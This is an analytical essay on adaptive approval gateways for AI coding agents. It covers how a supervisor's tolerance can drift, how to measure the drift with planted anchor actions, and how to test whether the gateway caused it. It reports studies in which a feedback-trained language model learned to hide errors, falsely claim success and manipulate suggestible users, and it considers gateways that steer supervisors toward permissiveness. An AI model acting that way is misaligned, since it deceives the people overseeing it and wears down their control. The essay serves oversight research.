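Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender to show left-wing, centrist or right-wing articles to five simulated users, with 30 recommendations per session. They assumed, based on research into polarisation, that seeing articles from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on articles from their own side. With left-leaning users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning their views, then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half, it got more clicks by showing them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-leaning users.

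The tampering strategy earned little more reward than a simple recommender that chose at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source. Repeated training runs still produced tampering. The simulation was much simpler than a real platform, and Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that it reveals little about how tampering would look on one.

A gateway that could choose its prompts freely might find a comparable strategy. The illustrated climb starts at 30 prompts a day, and each answer moves tolerance by 0.01. If the gateway first sent 100 extra prompts about trivial actions and the developer approved 97% of them, tolerance would rise by 0.94 units, as much as about 277 ordinary prompts would raise it.

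| Total prompts after | Without the extra prompts | With the extra prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | about 160 | about 170 |
| 30 days | about 410 | about 330 |

A weekly score would discourage this strategy and a monthly one would reward it. The calculation assumes that approving a trivial action raises the supervisor's tolerance as much as any other approval, which may well be false. Ou's gateway could not follow the strategy anyway, because it prompts only about actions in the ask region.

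### Language models trained on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues found similar behaviour in a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which they repeatedly trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one task, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to try it.

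In another task, the model tried to book a ticket but got an error the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when it mentioned the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip. Supervisors also often have to judge a command without seeing everything it does. If training rewarded a coding agent for getting its actions approved, the agent could gain from misleading its supervisor, whatever the gateway did.

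Even when only 2% of users in a therapy task rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background and behaved normally with everyone else. A gateway trained across many supervisors could in principle single out the most suggestible ones in the same way, and averages over all supervisors would barely change.

Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes produced subtler manipulation.

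Language models played all of these users, and Williams and colleagues instructed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The researchers regard the task in which users take harmful advice and enjoy the result as unrealistic. The experiments therefore show that training can find a weakness in those who give feedback, but not how common such weaknesses are among supervisors.

Some evidence from real people suggests that designers can deliberately change the feedback a learner receives. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests ways of making people's choices fit the assumptions of the system that learns from them. One method trains people to compare options in a particular way. Another changes the question they answer, but this had a significant effect only in some settings. The purpose is to learn people's goals more accurately, and nobody tried to make the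 participants more permissive. But the wording of a permission prompt might influence a supervisor's answers in a similar way.

### Learning and steering

How much a gateway could gain by changing its supervisor depends on how far it can change them. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, distinguish learning, which fits a model to people as they are, from steering, which moves people towards behaviour that suits the company. They define a company's performative power as

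P = the largest value, over all actions f open to the company, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

where z(u) is person u's current data and z_f(u) is what their data would be if the company took action f. If L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit, then

loss after ordinary learning ≤ lowest achievable loss + 4LP

Both losses are measured after people have reacted to the model. If the company's power P is zero, it can do no better than learn from existing data. With more power, steering people may reduce its loss, but the formula gives only an upper limit on the gain.

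For the one-number gateway, P is the size of the response strength s times the largest change the gateway can make to its estimate. If s is 0.5 and the estimate can change by at most 1, P is 0.5. Limiting the change to 0.2 reduces P to 0.1, even though the supervisor is as easily influenced as before.

In a simplified market model, Hardt and colleagues find that personalised decisions increase a company's power, while competition and outside options reduce it. People in that model deliberately adapt to get a favourable decision, so the result may not apply to supervisors whose tolerance changes gradually. Still, an adaptive gateway is designed to personalise its decisions, and a developer whose employer requires one coding agent has no outside option.

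### A gateway rewarded for permissiveness

The one-number gateway can show how much an incentive adds to ordinary drift. The supervisor's tolerance is again T = T₀ + sθ, where θ is the gateway's estimate. Suppose the designers also reward the gateway by an amount c for each unit of θ, because a more permissive gateway interrupts less. (This c has nothing to do with the supervisor's criterion.) The loss becomes

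½(T − θ)² − cθ

where the ½ only keeps the formulas tidy. A gateway that retrains on the tolerance it has just observed treats T as fixed. The loss is then lowest at θ = T + c, so the gateway settles where θ = T₀ + sθ + c:

stable point = (T₀ + c)/(1 − s)

The performative optimum takes the gateway's influence into account. Replacing T with T₀ + sθ turns the loss into ½[(1 − s)θ − T₀]² − cθ, which is lowest at

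performative optimum = T₀/(1 − s) + c/(1 − s)²

With T₀ = 1, s = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the stable point is 2.2 and the optimum is 2.4. The table gives other cases with the same T₀ and c.

| Response strength s | Settles without the reward at | Settles with the reward at | Optimum with the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
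| 0.9 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 20.0 |

When s is 0.5, most of the increase comes from drift, which raises the estimate from 1 to 2 without any reward. The reward adds 0.2, and steering adds another 0.2. When s is 0.9, steering adds 9 units, as much as drift. If permissiveness makes the supervisor stricter, as in the first row, a gateway that accounts for its influence is slightly less permissive than one that doesn't.

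At s = 0.5, the steering gateway is also less accurate, overestimating the supervisor's tolerance by 0.2 instead of 0.1. Its higher estimate raises tolerance from 2.1 to 2.2, but the loss improves only from −0.215 to −0.220. As with the simulated recommender, a very small gain can be enough to favour steering.

Without the reward, both formulas give T₀/(1 − s), so the gateway gains nothing by steering. That is because it observes tolerance exactly and can reach zero error with any supervisor. A gateway scored on yes-or-no answers could still gain from a more predictable supervisor.

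Finding the optimum is much harder than finding a stable point, which usually requires only repeated retraining. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that finding the optimum requires knowing how people would respond to every possible model. A gateway with one supervisor has little chance to learn this, but a company that tries many versions on thousands of developers could come closer.

### Whose tolerance should count?

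A supervisor who has become more tolerant may be perfectly happy with a gateway that rarely asks. The same person might have objected strongly at the start of the project. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare eight answers to the general question of which preferences an AI system should serve when it can change them. They find that each can either encourage unwanted influence or rule out almost everything useful. Applied to a gateway, the eight are:

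| Standard | What the gateway would serve | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Current | The supervisor's tolerance at the time of each action | Over a long period, it can pay to raise tolerance |
| Final | Their tolerance at the end, applied to everything before | Justifies any change the gateway manages to produce |
| Original | Their tolerance at the start | Locks in early views, and can still lead to influence |
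| Natural | The tolerance they would have had without the gateway | Gives up on improving their judgement, and can still lead to influence |
| Constrained | Their current tolerance, provided the gateway leaves its natural course unchanged | May leave the gateway almost nothing to do |
| Short-sighted | Their tolerance at the next decision only | Some influence pays immediately, and planning suffers |
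| Privileged | One tolerance chosen as correct, such as the one they would endorse on reflection | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still change the supervisor |
| Unanimous | Only what every version of the supervisor prefers to having no gateway | Perhaps nothing qualifies |

The current standard can go wrong, even though it seems to respect the supervisor most. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first such recommendation at −100, but once converted he rates each further one at 100. Over three or more steps, converting him gives the highest total. Adding up the ratings over fewer steps removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks immediately and loses the reader's trust only later. A gateway scored on getting the next prompt approved could similarly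 score higher by describing a risky action in reassuring terms.

Holding the gateway to the supervisor's original tolerance would prevent it from treating later drift in that tolerance as consent. It would also rule out relaxing for good reasons, such as the agent having become safer. A gateway held to the original tolerance can still change the supervisor. A developer who at first wants to see every file write may get so many prompts that they stop reading them.

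The natural standard needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline could reverse the conclusion. If the alternative to the gateway is approving everything by hand, tolerance might rise faster without the gateway, as it does in the illustrated climb, so a gateway that made its supervisor considerably laxer would appear to have protected them. If the alternative is an agent that cannot act at all, almost any rise in tolerance would count as the gateway's influence.

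One response to this uncertainty is to use several standards together. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues did this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), using simulated users whose choices were easier to predict if they had certain preferences. The researchers trained one recommender only on long-term engagement and rewarded another for engagement as judged by three sets of preferences: the users' current ones, their initial ones, and those they would have developed with random recommendations.

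| Engagement judged by | Trained on engagement alone | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The combined reward kept users much closer to both baselines but reduced ordinary engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues had designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and they don't recommend keeping preferences fixed. A similar penalty would make a gateway send more prompts, including some that would seem pointless to a supervisor who had become more tolerant for good reasons.

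The best target is probably the tolerance a supervisor would endorse on reflection, because that depends partly on facts. A developer who learned what their approvals had led to could separate actions that proved harmless from those they had merely got used to. The gateway can't learn this difference from clicks. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people say directly which changes in themselves they would accept, though their mathematical model cannot yet represent this.

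It is unclear, though, which of a supervisor's judgements is the reflective one. In Yan's experiment, some participants approved kinds of action they had earlier said they would never allow. No prompt could have influenced their earlier answers, but they took the details into account when they later gave approval.

All eight standards also consider only the supervisor's own preferences. If an approved command leaks a company's customer records, the customers bear much of the harm, and they may object even if the supervisor would approve the same command again after careful thought.

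## How can one tell that tolerance has moved?

The most direct way to tell whether a supervisor's tolerance has moved is to ask them about equally risky actions at different times and compare the answers. Their ordinary approval rate is a poor substitute because it can rise for four reasons, only two of which involve a change in the supervisor.

An approval rate can rise because the agent has become safer and proposes fewer actions worth denying, or because the mix of actions has become easier. Suppose a developer approves 98% of file edits and 80% of package installs. If installs fall from half of the prompts to a tenth, with file edits making up the rest, the approval rate rises from 89% to 96% even though the developer treats each kind of action as before. The rate can also rise because the supervisor needs more evidence before denying anything (a higher criterion) or has become worse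 at spotting harm (poorer discrimination).

An adaptive gateway changes the mix of requests its supervisor sees whenever it stops asking about something, so a change in the approval rate could always be due to an easier or harder mix rather than a shift in tolerance. Comparing approval rates within each kind of action removes part of this problem. But a category such as "package installs" includes both well-known and obscure packages, and the comparison fails if the share of obscure ones changes.

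### Criterion or discrimination

Anthropic's testers denied 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 prompts. This drop could reflect a higher criterion for denial, worse discrimination between dangerous and harmless commands, or both. To separate these explanations, the table adds illustrative denial rates for harmless actions and applies the formulas for d′ and c. The last column assumes that 2% of prompts are harmful.

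| | Harmful actions denied | Harmless actions denied | d′ | c | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 | 96.7% |
| Late, if only the criterion moved | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 | 99.4% |
| Late, if discrimination fell | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 | 97.0% |

The value of c also rises when only discrimination falls. This is because the formula measures c from the midpoint between typical harmful and typical harmless actions, and that midpoint moves when the two come closer together.

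The approval rate is a bad guide to either change. When discrimination falls, the approval rate rises by only a quarter of a percentage point, even though the supervisor now approves 95% of the harmful actions instead of 83%.

The formula for d′ assumes that harmful actions vary no more in apparent danger than harmless ones, which may be wrong for agent actions. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested this assumption with 31 airport screeners, who inspected some bags normally and others with instructions to report threats more readily. Their d′ fell when they were told to report more readily, although eye tracking suggested that they searched the images just as well. One likely reason is that threats vary widely, from obvious to well hidden.

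Sterchi and colleagues recommend also calculating a measure that allows for this extra variety:

d_a = √(2/(1 + k²)) × [z(H) − k × z(F)]

H and F are again the shares of harmful and harmless actions denied, and k is the spread in apparent danger among harmless cases divided by the spread among harmful ones. A further experiment with 124 screeners put k at about 0.5. If k were also 0.5 for agent actions, a change in criterion alone would cut denials of harmless actions from 3% to about 0.06%, not to 0.5%. In that case, d′ would have stayed at 0.93 despite a real loss of discrimination. Nobody has measured k for agent actions, but dangerous commands certainly vary in how dangerous they look, from a plain instruction to wipe a disk to a script with one bad line in it.

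### Planted threats at airports

An anchor action is a test action of known riskiness that the supervisor sees at intervals. Because the anchors stay the same, or equally risky, a change in the supervisor's answers to them cannot come from a safer agent or an easier mix of actions. The gateway has to show the anchors even when it would normally allow or block such actions without asking, and it has to make sure that approving a harmful one has no effect.

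Airports have a similar practice, called threat image projection. The screening system inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, and records whether the screener reports it. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), this shows screeners threats more often, gives them feedback and measures their performance. At many airports, EU regulation requires screeners who miss too many of the inserted threats to retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

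At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners detected 88% of the planted threats. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images, they judged about a third unrealistic. Some threats appeared to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others lay where no attacker would leave them. Screeners rated threats inserted among loose items in a tray as unrealistic 65% of the time, compared with 8% for those inside a bag. They would therefore probably detect fewer than 88% of real threats.

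When measuring a change in tolerance, the absolute detection rate matters less than whether the anchors stay equally easy to recognise as planted. If supervisors learn to spot them, the detection rate will rise and hide a growing tolerance for real dangers. For example, a command to wipe the customer database looks out of place while the agent is adjusting the colours of a web page. Fitting each anchor to the current task would make it more convincing but make its riskiness less certain.

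Researchers have also used planted cases to study attention in real work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* notes that, of 608 indexed studies on the decline of attention over time, only four observed people doing their actual jobs. Two of those mixed simulated cases into live ones, and one of these two, with 16 radar operators, found no decline.

### Examiners who drift

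Examiners have the same problem as supervisors, because a rise in marks can mean better students or softer marking. In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022) had 38 examiners in a practical exam for medical students score filmed performances between the live ones. Each film appeared early for some examiners and late for others, so the quality of the films could not explain a difference between early and late scores.

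Examiners gave the same filmed performances an average score of 19.9 when they saw them early and 18.6 when they saw them late, on a scale from 6 to 27, so they had become stricter. An analysis of all the scores from the exam, most of them for live students, found no significant trend (p = 0.09), perhaps because differences between students obscured it. Anchors like these films can therefore reveal a change that is not detectable in routine records. The result is tentative because the examiners knew which performances were films.

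Tolerance does not drift in a consistent direction. Yeates and colleagues cite one earlier exam where scores rose by 0.88% per station and another where they fell by 0.14%. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay scoring became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. A supervisor might likewise relax about deletions while becoming warier of anything that sends data out, so anchors of a single kind could be misleading.

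Group averages can also hide changes in individuals. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Palermo, 2022) analysed the scoring of short written answers in American school tests. One answer in 20 was a hidden test item that experts had already scored. These items produced 644,670 scores from 1,329 people, or about 485 each. The group's accuracy did not drift, but individuals' accuracy varied considerably from day to day. Palermo measured only how far each score was from the experts' score, so the analysis can't show whether anyone had become stricter or more lenient.

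Rasch models can estimate that direction for each person. They place the difficulty of a task and the severity of the person judging it on one scale. Adapted to a supervisor who only approves or denies, the model is

Pr(approve) = 1/(1 + e^(−1.7(T − r)))

where r is the anchor's riskiness and T is the supervisor's tolerance in a given week. With the factor of 1.7, this curve is almost identical to Φ(T − r), the approval curve in the illustrated climb. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, adds the assumption that a person's severity in each period is probably close to their severity in the previous one. In simulations, this reduced the typical error in estimated severity from 0.24 to 0.17.

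Uto also tested the model on raters who drifted on purpose. Each rater scored 134 essays over four days, and one was told to become harsher every day. The model's estimate of that rater's severity rose from −1.19 on the first day to 0.32 on the last. For a rater told to become more lenient, it fell from 0.73 to −0.03. But each rater gave about 33 scores a day on a five-point scale, which provide far more information than an occasional approval or denial.

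### How many anchors it takes

Suppose a company wants to know whether a supervisor's denials of harmful anchors have fallen from 17% to 5%. For an 80% chance of detecting such a fall at the usual 5% significance level, the number of anchors needed in each period is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two denial rates and p̄ is their average. The answer is about 105 before and 105 after. If one prompt in 20 is an anchor, a developer who answers 30 prompts a day needs 70 days to complete each period. At four prompts a day, the rate after two units of the illustrated climb, each period takes almost a year and a half.

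Finding out whether it was the criterion or discrimination that changed requires more answers. Detecting a fall in denials of harmless actions from 3% to 0.5% takes about 430 in each period. These can be answers to ordinary prompts, if somebody has checked that the actions are harmless and that the prompts from the two periods are comparable.

Detecting a shift in tolerance takes fewer borderline anchors than blatantly harmful ones. If a supervisor initially denies a borderline anchor half the time, the same shift reduces denials to about 24%, and 55 anchors per period are enough to detect it. However, a shift on borderline actions does not prove that the supervisor has also become laxer about serious ones.

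A company could instead pool results across its supervisors. Anthropic's study in effect used one anchor for each of more than a thousand people. With 105 supervisors, one anchor each per period would reveal a change in the group's average, but would miss individual changes in opposite directions that offset each other.

Accepting more false alarms also reduces the number of anchors needed. The US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) has its raters rescore answers from earlier years of a national school assessment. According to NCES's *t statistics*, supervisors there divide the average change in score by its standard error and stop scoring if the result is outside ±1.5, rather than the usual limit of about ±1.96. NCES accepts that about 15% of checks will be false alarms, which makes sense when the remedy is a discussion or some retraining. With that limit, 74 anchors per period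 would be enough instead of 105. But if a company ran ten such checks on a supervisor who hadn't changed, it would have an 80% chance of at least one false alarm.

The choice of anchors can also make tolerance seem to move when it hasn't. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess show in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that the usual statistics can be wrong if they ignore how researchers selected the old papers for rescoring. A gateway would have a simple version of this problem if it reused actions that the supervisor had once denied. Suppose the supervisor approves a certain kind of deployment 60% of the time. The denied cases have an earlier approval rate of 0% by construction, so approval appears to jump to 60% when the gateway shows them again. Choosing anchors by their riskiness, without regard to past answers, avoids this.

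### When anchors change the supervisor

Airports insert threats partly to change how screeners behave, but that change is a drawback if the aim is only to measure them. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is really harmful, and one in 20 is a harmful anchor. The supervisor then sees harmful actions about 50 times as often as they would without anchors. If this makes them stricter, the anchor results overstate how careful they would otherwise be.

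Whether this happens may depend on feedback. In the skin-lesion study, Wolfe found that one run of images influenced the next only if people had received feedback. Anchors without feedback may therefore disturb tolerance less than anchors followed by a message that the supervisor has missed a danger. But without feedback, a harmful approval will appear to the supervisor to have been right.

Some organisations want anchors to affect the raters. NCES has teams score a set of answers with known scores after any break longer than 15 minutes, to refresh their training and prevent drift. This helps scoring quality, but the record no longer shows how far the raters would have drifted on their own.

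Anchors could also affect trust in the prompts. A supervisor who knows about them may read more carefully in case the next prompt is a test, or may assume an alarming command is a drill and approve it because drills never run. Nobody has tested which reaction is more common among people supervising agents. A supervisor who sees the same anchor every week may also start approving it out of habit. Drawing from a large pool of equally risky anchors would make this less likely. The gateway must also not learn from the answers, or the test will alter the estimate it is meant to check.

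### Sudden shifts and slow drift

Comparing two long periods means waiting until the end of the second. Control charts, which factories use to detect when a machine goes out of adjustment, check for a change after every new result. A simple chart for a supervisor sounds an alarm after 20 approvals of harmful anchors in a row. If the supervisor normally denies 17% of harmful anchors, a false alarm occurs about once every 239 anchors on average. If the denial rate suddenly drops to 5%, the alarm comes after an average of 36 anchors. That is much quicker than collecting another 105 anchors, but it requires a reliable figure for the supervisor's normal denial rate.

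Changepoint detection does not need such a figure in advance. It compares how well the answers fit a single approval rate with how well they fit a rate that changed at some point. Ou mentions it as an option, but the simulated gateway relies on forgetting instead. A developer who normally approves 90% of deployments would, by chance alone, approve five or fewer in only about one of every 600 sets of ten. A few answers can therefore reveal a large, sudden change, as long as the gateway is still asking about deployments.

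Slow drift is much harder to detect, especially if the alarm relies on errors in the gateway's predictions. A gateway that forgets old answers stays up to date, so those errors remain small. In the illustrated climb, tolerance rises by about 0.0034 units per prompt. If the gateway estimates tolerance from the last 50 answers, its estimate is about 25 prompts out of date and therefore too low by 0.085 units. This makes the predicted chance of approval wrong by at most 3.4 percentage points. Distinguishing an error that small from chance takes at least 1,700 prompts, and by then tolerance would have risen by nearly six units.

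A chart of the approval rate would be no better, because the rate stays at 67% throughout the illustrated climb in tolerance. When the approval rate does rise, the supervisor becomes easier to predict and the gateway's accuracy improves. An alarm for worsening predictions would not go off in either case.

Comparing the supervisor's tolerance with a fixed point in the past, instead of with last week, shows how far it has moved. Measured from the start of the project, tolerance rises by 0.69 units after about 200 prompts, equivalent to a fall in denials from 17% to 5%. NCES's rescoring also uses a fixed reference, because the old scores never change.

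Operators can make a similar comparison without sending extra prompts by keeping a fixed list of actions and recording each week the gateway's predicted probability that the supervisor would approve each one. Ou did this with one action in the simulation, and the prediction followed both the gradual growth of trust and its sudden loss, although it was consistently underconfident. The method works only where the gateway still has recent answers about similar actions, but it can help operators decide where to use anchors. If the prediction for a certain deployment has climbed from 40% to 80% in two months, a few dozen anchors of that kind could confirm that the supervisor's tolerance has risen, but they could not show why.

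## How can one tell that the gateway caused the change?

The most reliable way to tell is to vary the gateway at random, across supervisors or over time, and check whether supervisors' tolerance varies with it. Ordinary records aren't enough, because a supervisor's tolerance and the gateway's estimate of it can rise together for other reasons. For example, the supervisor may become more tolerant because the agent has improved, and the gateway then raises its estimate. Successive estimates would also be similar even if the gateway had no effect on the supervisor, because a developer who readily approves package installs in March will probably do so in April.

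Nobody has run such an experiment on an approval gateway. The methods come mostly from search engines, online advertising and marketplaces.

### Adding noise to predictions

Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, give the example of a classifier that uses a high click rate as evidence that a search result is news. If the search engine features the results that the classifier labels as news, they get more clicks, which raises the classifier's confidence that they are news.

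Wager and colleagues define feedback as the difference between the prediction a system makes and the one it would have made if it had never published its earlier predictions. Nobody can observe the second prediction, so they estimate the difference with artificial noise:

1. The system calculates its prediction for each case as usual.
2. It adds a small random number, keeps a record of that number, and acts on the total.
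3. In the next period, it calculates a new prediction for each case.
4. The researchers test whether the new predictions depend on the random numbers.

Nothing about a case can explain such a dependence, because the numbers were random. The earlier prediction must have influenced the later one. If the influence is linear, its slope is

β̂ = Cov(next prediction, noise) / Var(noise)

A slope of 0.3 means that raising today's prediction by one unit raises the next one by 0.3. With n independent predictions, the standard error of this estimate is approximately

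(standard deviation of the next predictions) / (standard deviation of the noise × √n)

Wager and colleagues reduce the error by first subtracting the part of each new prediction that the old one explains. They also extend the method from a straight line to a curve with jumps, but this requires knowing where to look for the jumps. For a gateway, the obvious places to look are its cut-offs.

Their pilot study used a classifier from a working search engine and about 100,000 historical data points, half for fitting the classifier and half for simulating feedback. The researchers added artificial feedback using half a dozen rules, such as raising one of a case's features after a positive prediction. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 over five simulated periods, the method recovered the general shape of the feedback, even though the rules violated one of its assumptions. The pilot shows that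 the method can find artificial feedback in realistic data, but it did not find a loop that had arisen by itself.

More noise makes feedback easier to measure but makes the published predictions worse. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) simulated a year of weekly predictions with a feedback slope of 0.3 and used the estimated slope to correct each week's predictions. Noise of 0.7 worked well. With noise of 0.1, the early corrections were too imprecise to help. With noise of 1.3, the early predictions were poor, and later ones did not improve enough to make up for it.

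### How much data a gateway would need

Suppose a gateway adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to its estimates on Ou's scale. This would typically move a predicted approval probability of 90% by about 0.9 percentage points. If the next estimates naturally vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the slope is 0.10 after 10,000 decisions. One project yields roughly 500 decisions, which would give a standard error of 0.45.

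An error of 0.45 makes the result almost useless. If the measured slope were 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.4 to 1.4, a range that includes both no feedback and runaway feedback. A company would have to pool 20 such projects to bring the error down to 0.10, and the pooled average could hide a few supervisors who responded much more strongly.

Subtracting what the old estimates explain would reduce the error. If this cut the unexplained variation from 0.5 to 0.2, the error after 500 decisions would fall to 0.18. Raising the noise to 0.25 instead would cut the error to 0.09, but the gateway would then sometimes run actions that it expected the supervisor to deny 15% of the time.

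These figures are optimistic, because the noise affects what a supervisor sees only when it pushes an action across a cut-off. Most actions are too far from either cut-off for that to happen.

A slope above zero also wouldn't prove that the supervisor had changed. If noise causes an extra prompt about an install, the gateway gets an extra answer. If the gateway's estimate was too low, that answer will tend to raise it, even if the supervisor's tolerance hasn't changed. To isolate a change in the supervisor, researchers would have to measure the effect on answers to anchor actions instead of on the gateway's next estimate.

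### A change that affects every action

Adding noise to single actions has a more basic weakness. The method compares actions with positive noise to actions with negative noise, so it can detect that treating package installs more permissively makes a developer laxer about package installs. But if a permissive gateway makes the developer laxer about everything, the method can't detect it, because both groups of actions are affected equally.

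Suppose a supervisor's tolerance for each action rises by 0.1 for every unit increase in the gateway's estimate for that action, and by 1.0 for every unit increase in its average estimate across all actions. If all the estimates rise together by one unit, tolerance rises by 1.1, which is enough for a runaway. With 500 separate actions, independent noise barely moves the average, so the method would report a slope of about 0.10 and miss the risk of a runaway.

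Wager and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot identify a shift common to all predictions, and they set the average feedback to zero. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, make a related distinction between changing a single prediction and deploying a new model for everybody. The two have different effects if one person's prediction can affect another person's outcome. The same is true if the prediction for one action can affect a supervisor's answer about another.

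### Assigning supervisors at random

To detect a general change, an experiment has to vary the whole gateway. A company could randomly give some supervisors an adaptive gateway and others a frozen one, which starts with the same estimates but never updates them. The company could then use anchor actions to check whether tolerance in the two groups diverges. An improvement in the agent should affect both groups, so it would not by itself create a difference.

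The trial has to begin before the loop settles. In the one-number gateway with an original tolerance of 1 and a response strength of 0.8, an adaptive gateway that starts with an estimate of 1 eventually raises the supervisor's tolerance to 5, while a gateway frozen at 1 raises it only to 1.8. If the company waits until the estimate has reached 5 before freezing half of the gateways, tolerance stays at 5 in both groups, and the trial would show no difference even though the loop had raised tolerance fivefold.

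The company can measure the response strength without letting the loop run by freezing two gateways at different estimates. If it freezes one at 1 and the other at 2, tolerance settles at 1.8 and 2.6, and the difference of 0.8 is the response strength. The company has to hold both settings long enough for the supervisors to finish adjusting. A wider gap between the settings gives a more precise measurement but exposes one group to a more permissive gateway.

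A frozen gateway still filters, so it may also change its supervisors. To test this, a third group could see an unfiltered random sample of the agent's actions, with as many prompts per day as the frozen group. If this group's tolerance differed from the frozen group's, the mix of prompts would be the likely cause, because both groups saw the same number.

The size of such a trial depends more on the number of supervisors than on the number of prompts. Suppose supervisors deny 17% of harmful anchors under a frozen gateway and 10% under an adaptive one. An 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about 373 independent answers in each group. Answers from one person are not independent, because some people are stricter than others. If the correlation between two answers from the same person is 0.2, the requirements are:

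| Anchors per supervisor | Supervisors needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 373 |
| 10 | 105 |
| 50 | 81 |

Even with unlimited anchors, each group would need about 75 people. Testing everyone before the trial as well would reduce these numbers, because the analysis could then adjust for existing differences. If colleagues share permission rules or discuss what they approve, the company should assign each whole team to a single gateway, which raises the numbers again.

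Ten anchors for each of 210 supervisors, at ten seconds each, take only about six hours in total. The unfiltered group takes more time. If an agent proposes 200 actions a day and the gateway normally refers 30, showing a supervisor all 200 adds 170 prompts, or about 28 minutes a day. This changes the number of prompts as well as their mix, so fatigue could explain a difference between the groups. Showing a random sample of 30 avoids both problems, but the gateway then has to allow or block most of the doubtful actions itself, which means more risk or more interrupted work.

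### Evidence from advertising

Similar experiments have detected changes in people in other settings. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured "ads blindness", a decline in users' tendency to interact with the ads on its search page. It summarises *Focus on the Long-Term*, which reports that the change depended on the quality of the ads that users had previously seen or clicked. Approving a command has little in common with ignoring an ad, but the work establishes that an experiment can measure how past exposure changes people's later responses.

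*Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) describes an earlier design called cookie-cookie-day, which infers long-term effects by comparing cohorts of users. A gateway trial could do the same. The company would randomly choose when each supervisor moved from a frozen gateway to an adaptive one, and later give everybody the same prompts for a week. If supervisors with three months under the adaptive gateway approved more of them than supervisors who had just joined it, the prompts could not explain the difference. General experience with the agent could not easily explain it either, since both groups would have used the agent for equally long.

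### Alternating between gateways

When there are too few supervisors to split into groups, each can serve as their own comparison. In a switchback experiment, researchers repeatedly turn a treatment on and off for the same person or system. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) recounts that early versions alternated the diets of dairy cows, because milk yield differs so much from cow to cow. A supervisor could likewise alternate between an adaptive gateway and a frozen one. Every frozen period must use the original estimates, since freezing the latest ones would preserve whatever the adaptive gateway had learned.

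The main difficulty is carry-over, meaning that the effects of one period last into the next. A developer who became more tolerant in an adaptive week may still be more tolerant in the frozen week that follows. For example, suppose the adaptive gateway would eventually raise tolerance by 0.6 units, and that tolerance closes 10% of the remaining gap each working day, in either direction. Once the alternation reaches a regular pattern, a comparison of the two kinds of period gives:

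| Length of each period | Days discarded after each switch | Measured effect (true effect 0.6) | Periods in 250 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0 | 0.04 | 50 |
| 20 days | 0 | 0.18 | 12 |
| 20 days | 10 | 0.38 | 12 |
| 40 days | 20 | 0.54 | 6 |

Weekly switching would hide more than nine-tenths of the effect. Using long periods and discarding the first half of each recovers most of it but leaves only six periods in a year. The large number of prompts within each period doesn't make up for having so few periods, because precision depends on how many times the researchers assign a treatment. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) makes this point, and *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) likewise warns that many observations can come from few independent assignments. Both offer ways to investigate carry-over, and the first uses a series of experiments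 to estimate how long it lasts.

Hu and Wager prove that carry-over also increases the trial length needed for a precise estimate. In a standard switchback, halving the error can require a trial about eight times as long with carry-over, compared with four times as long without it. Discarding the observations just after each switch reduces the eightfold increase to close to fourfold.

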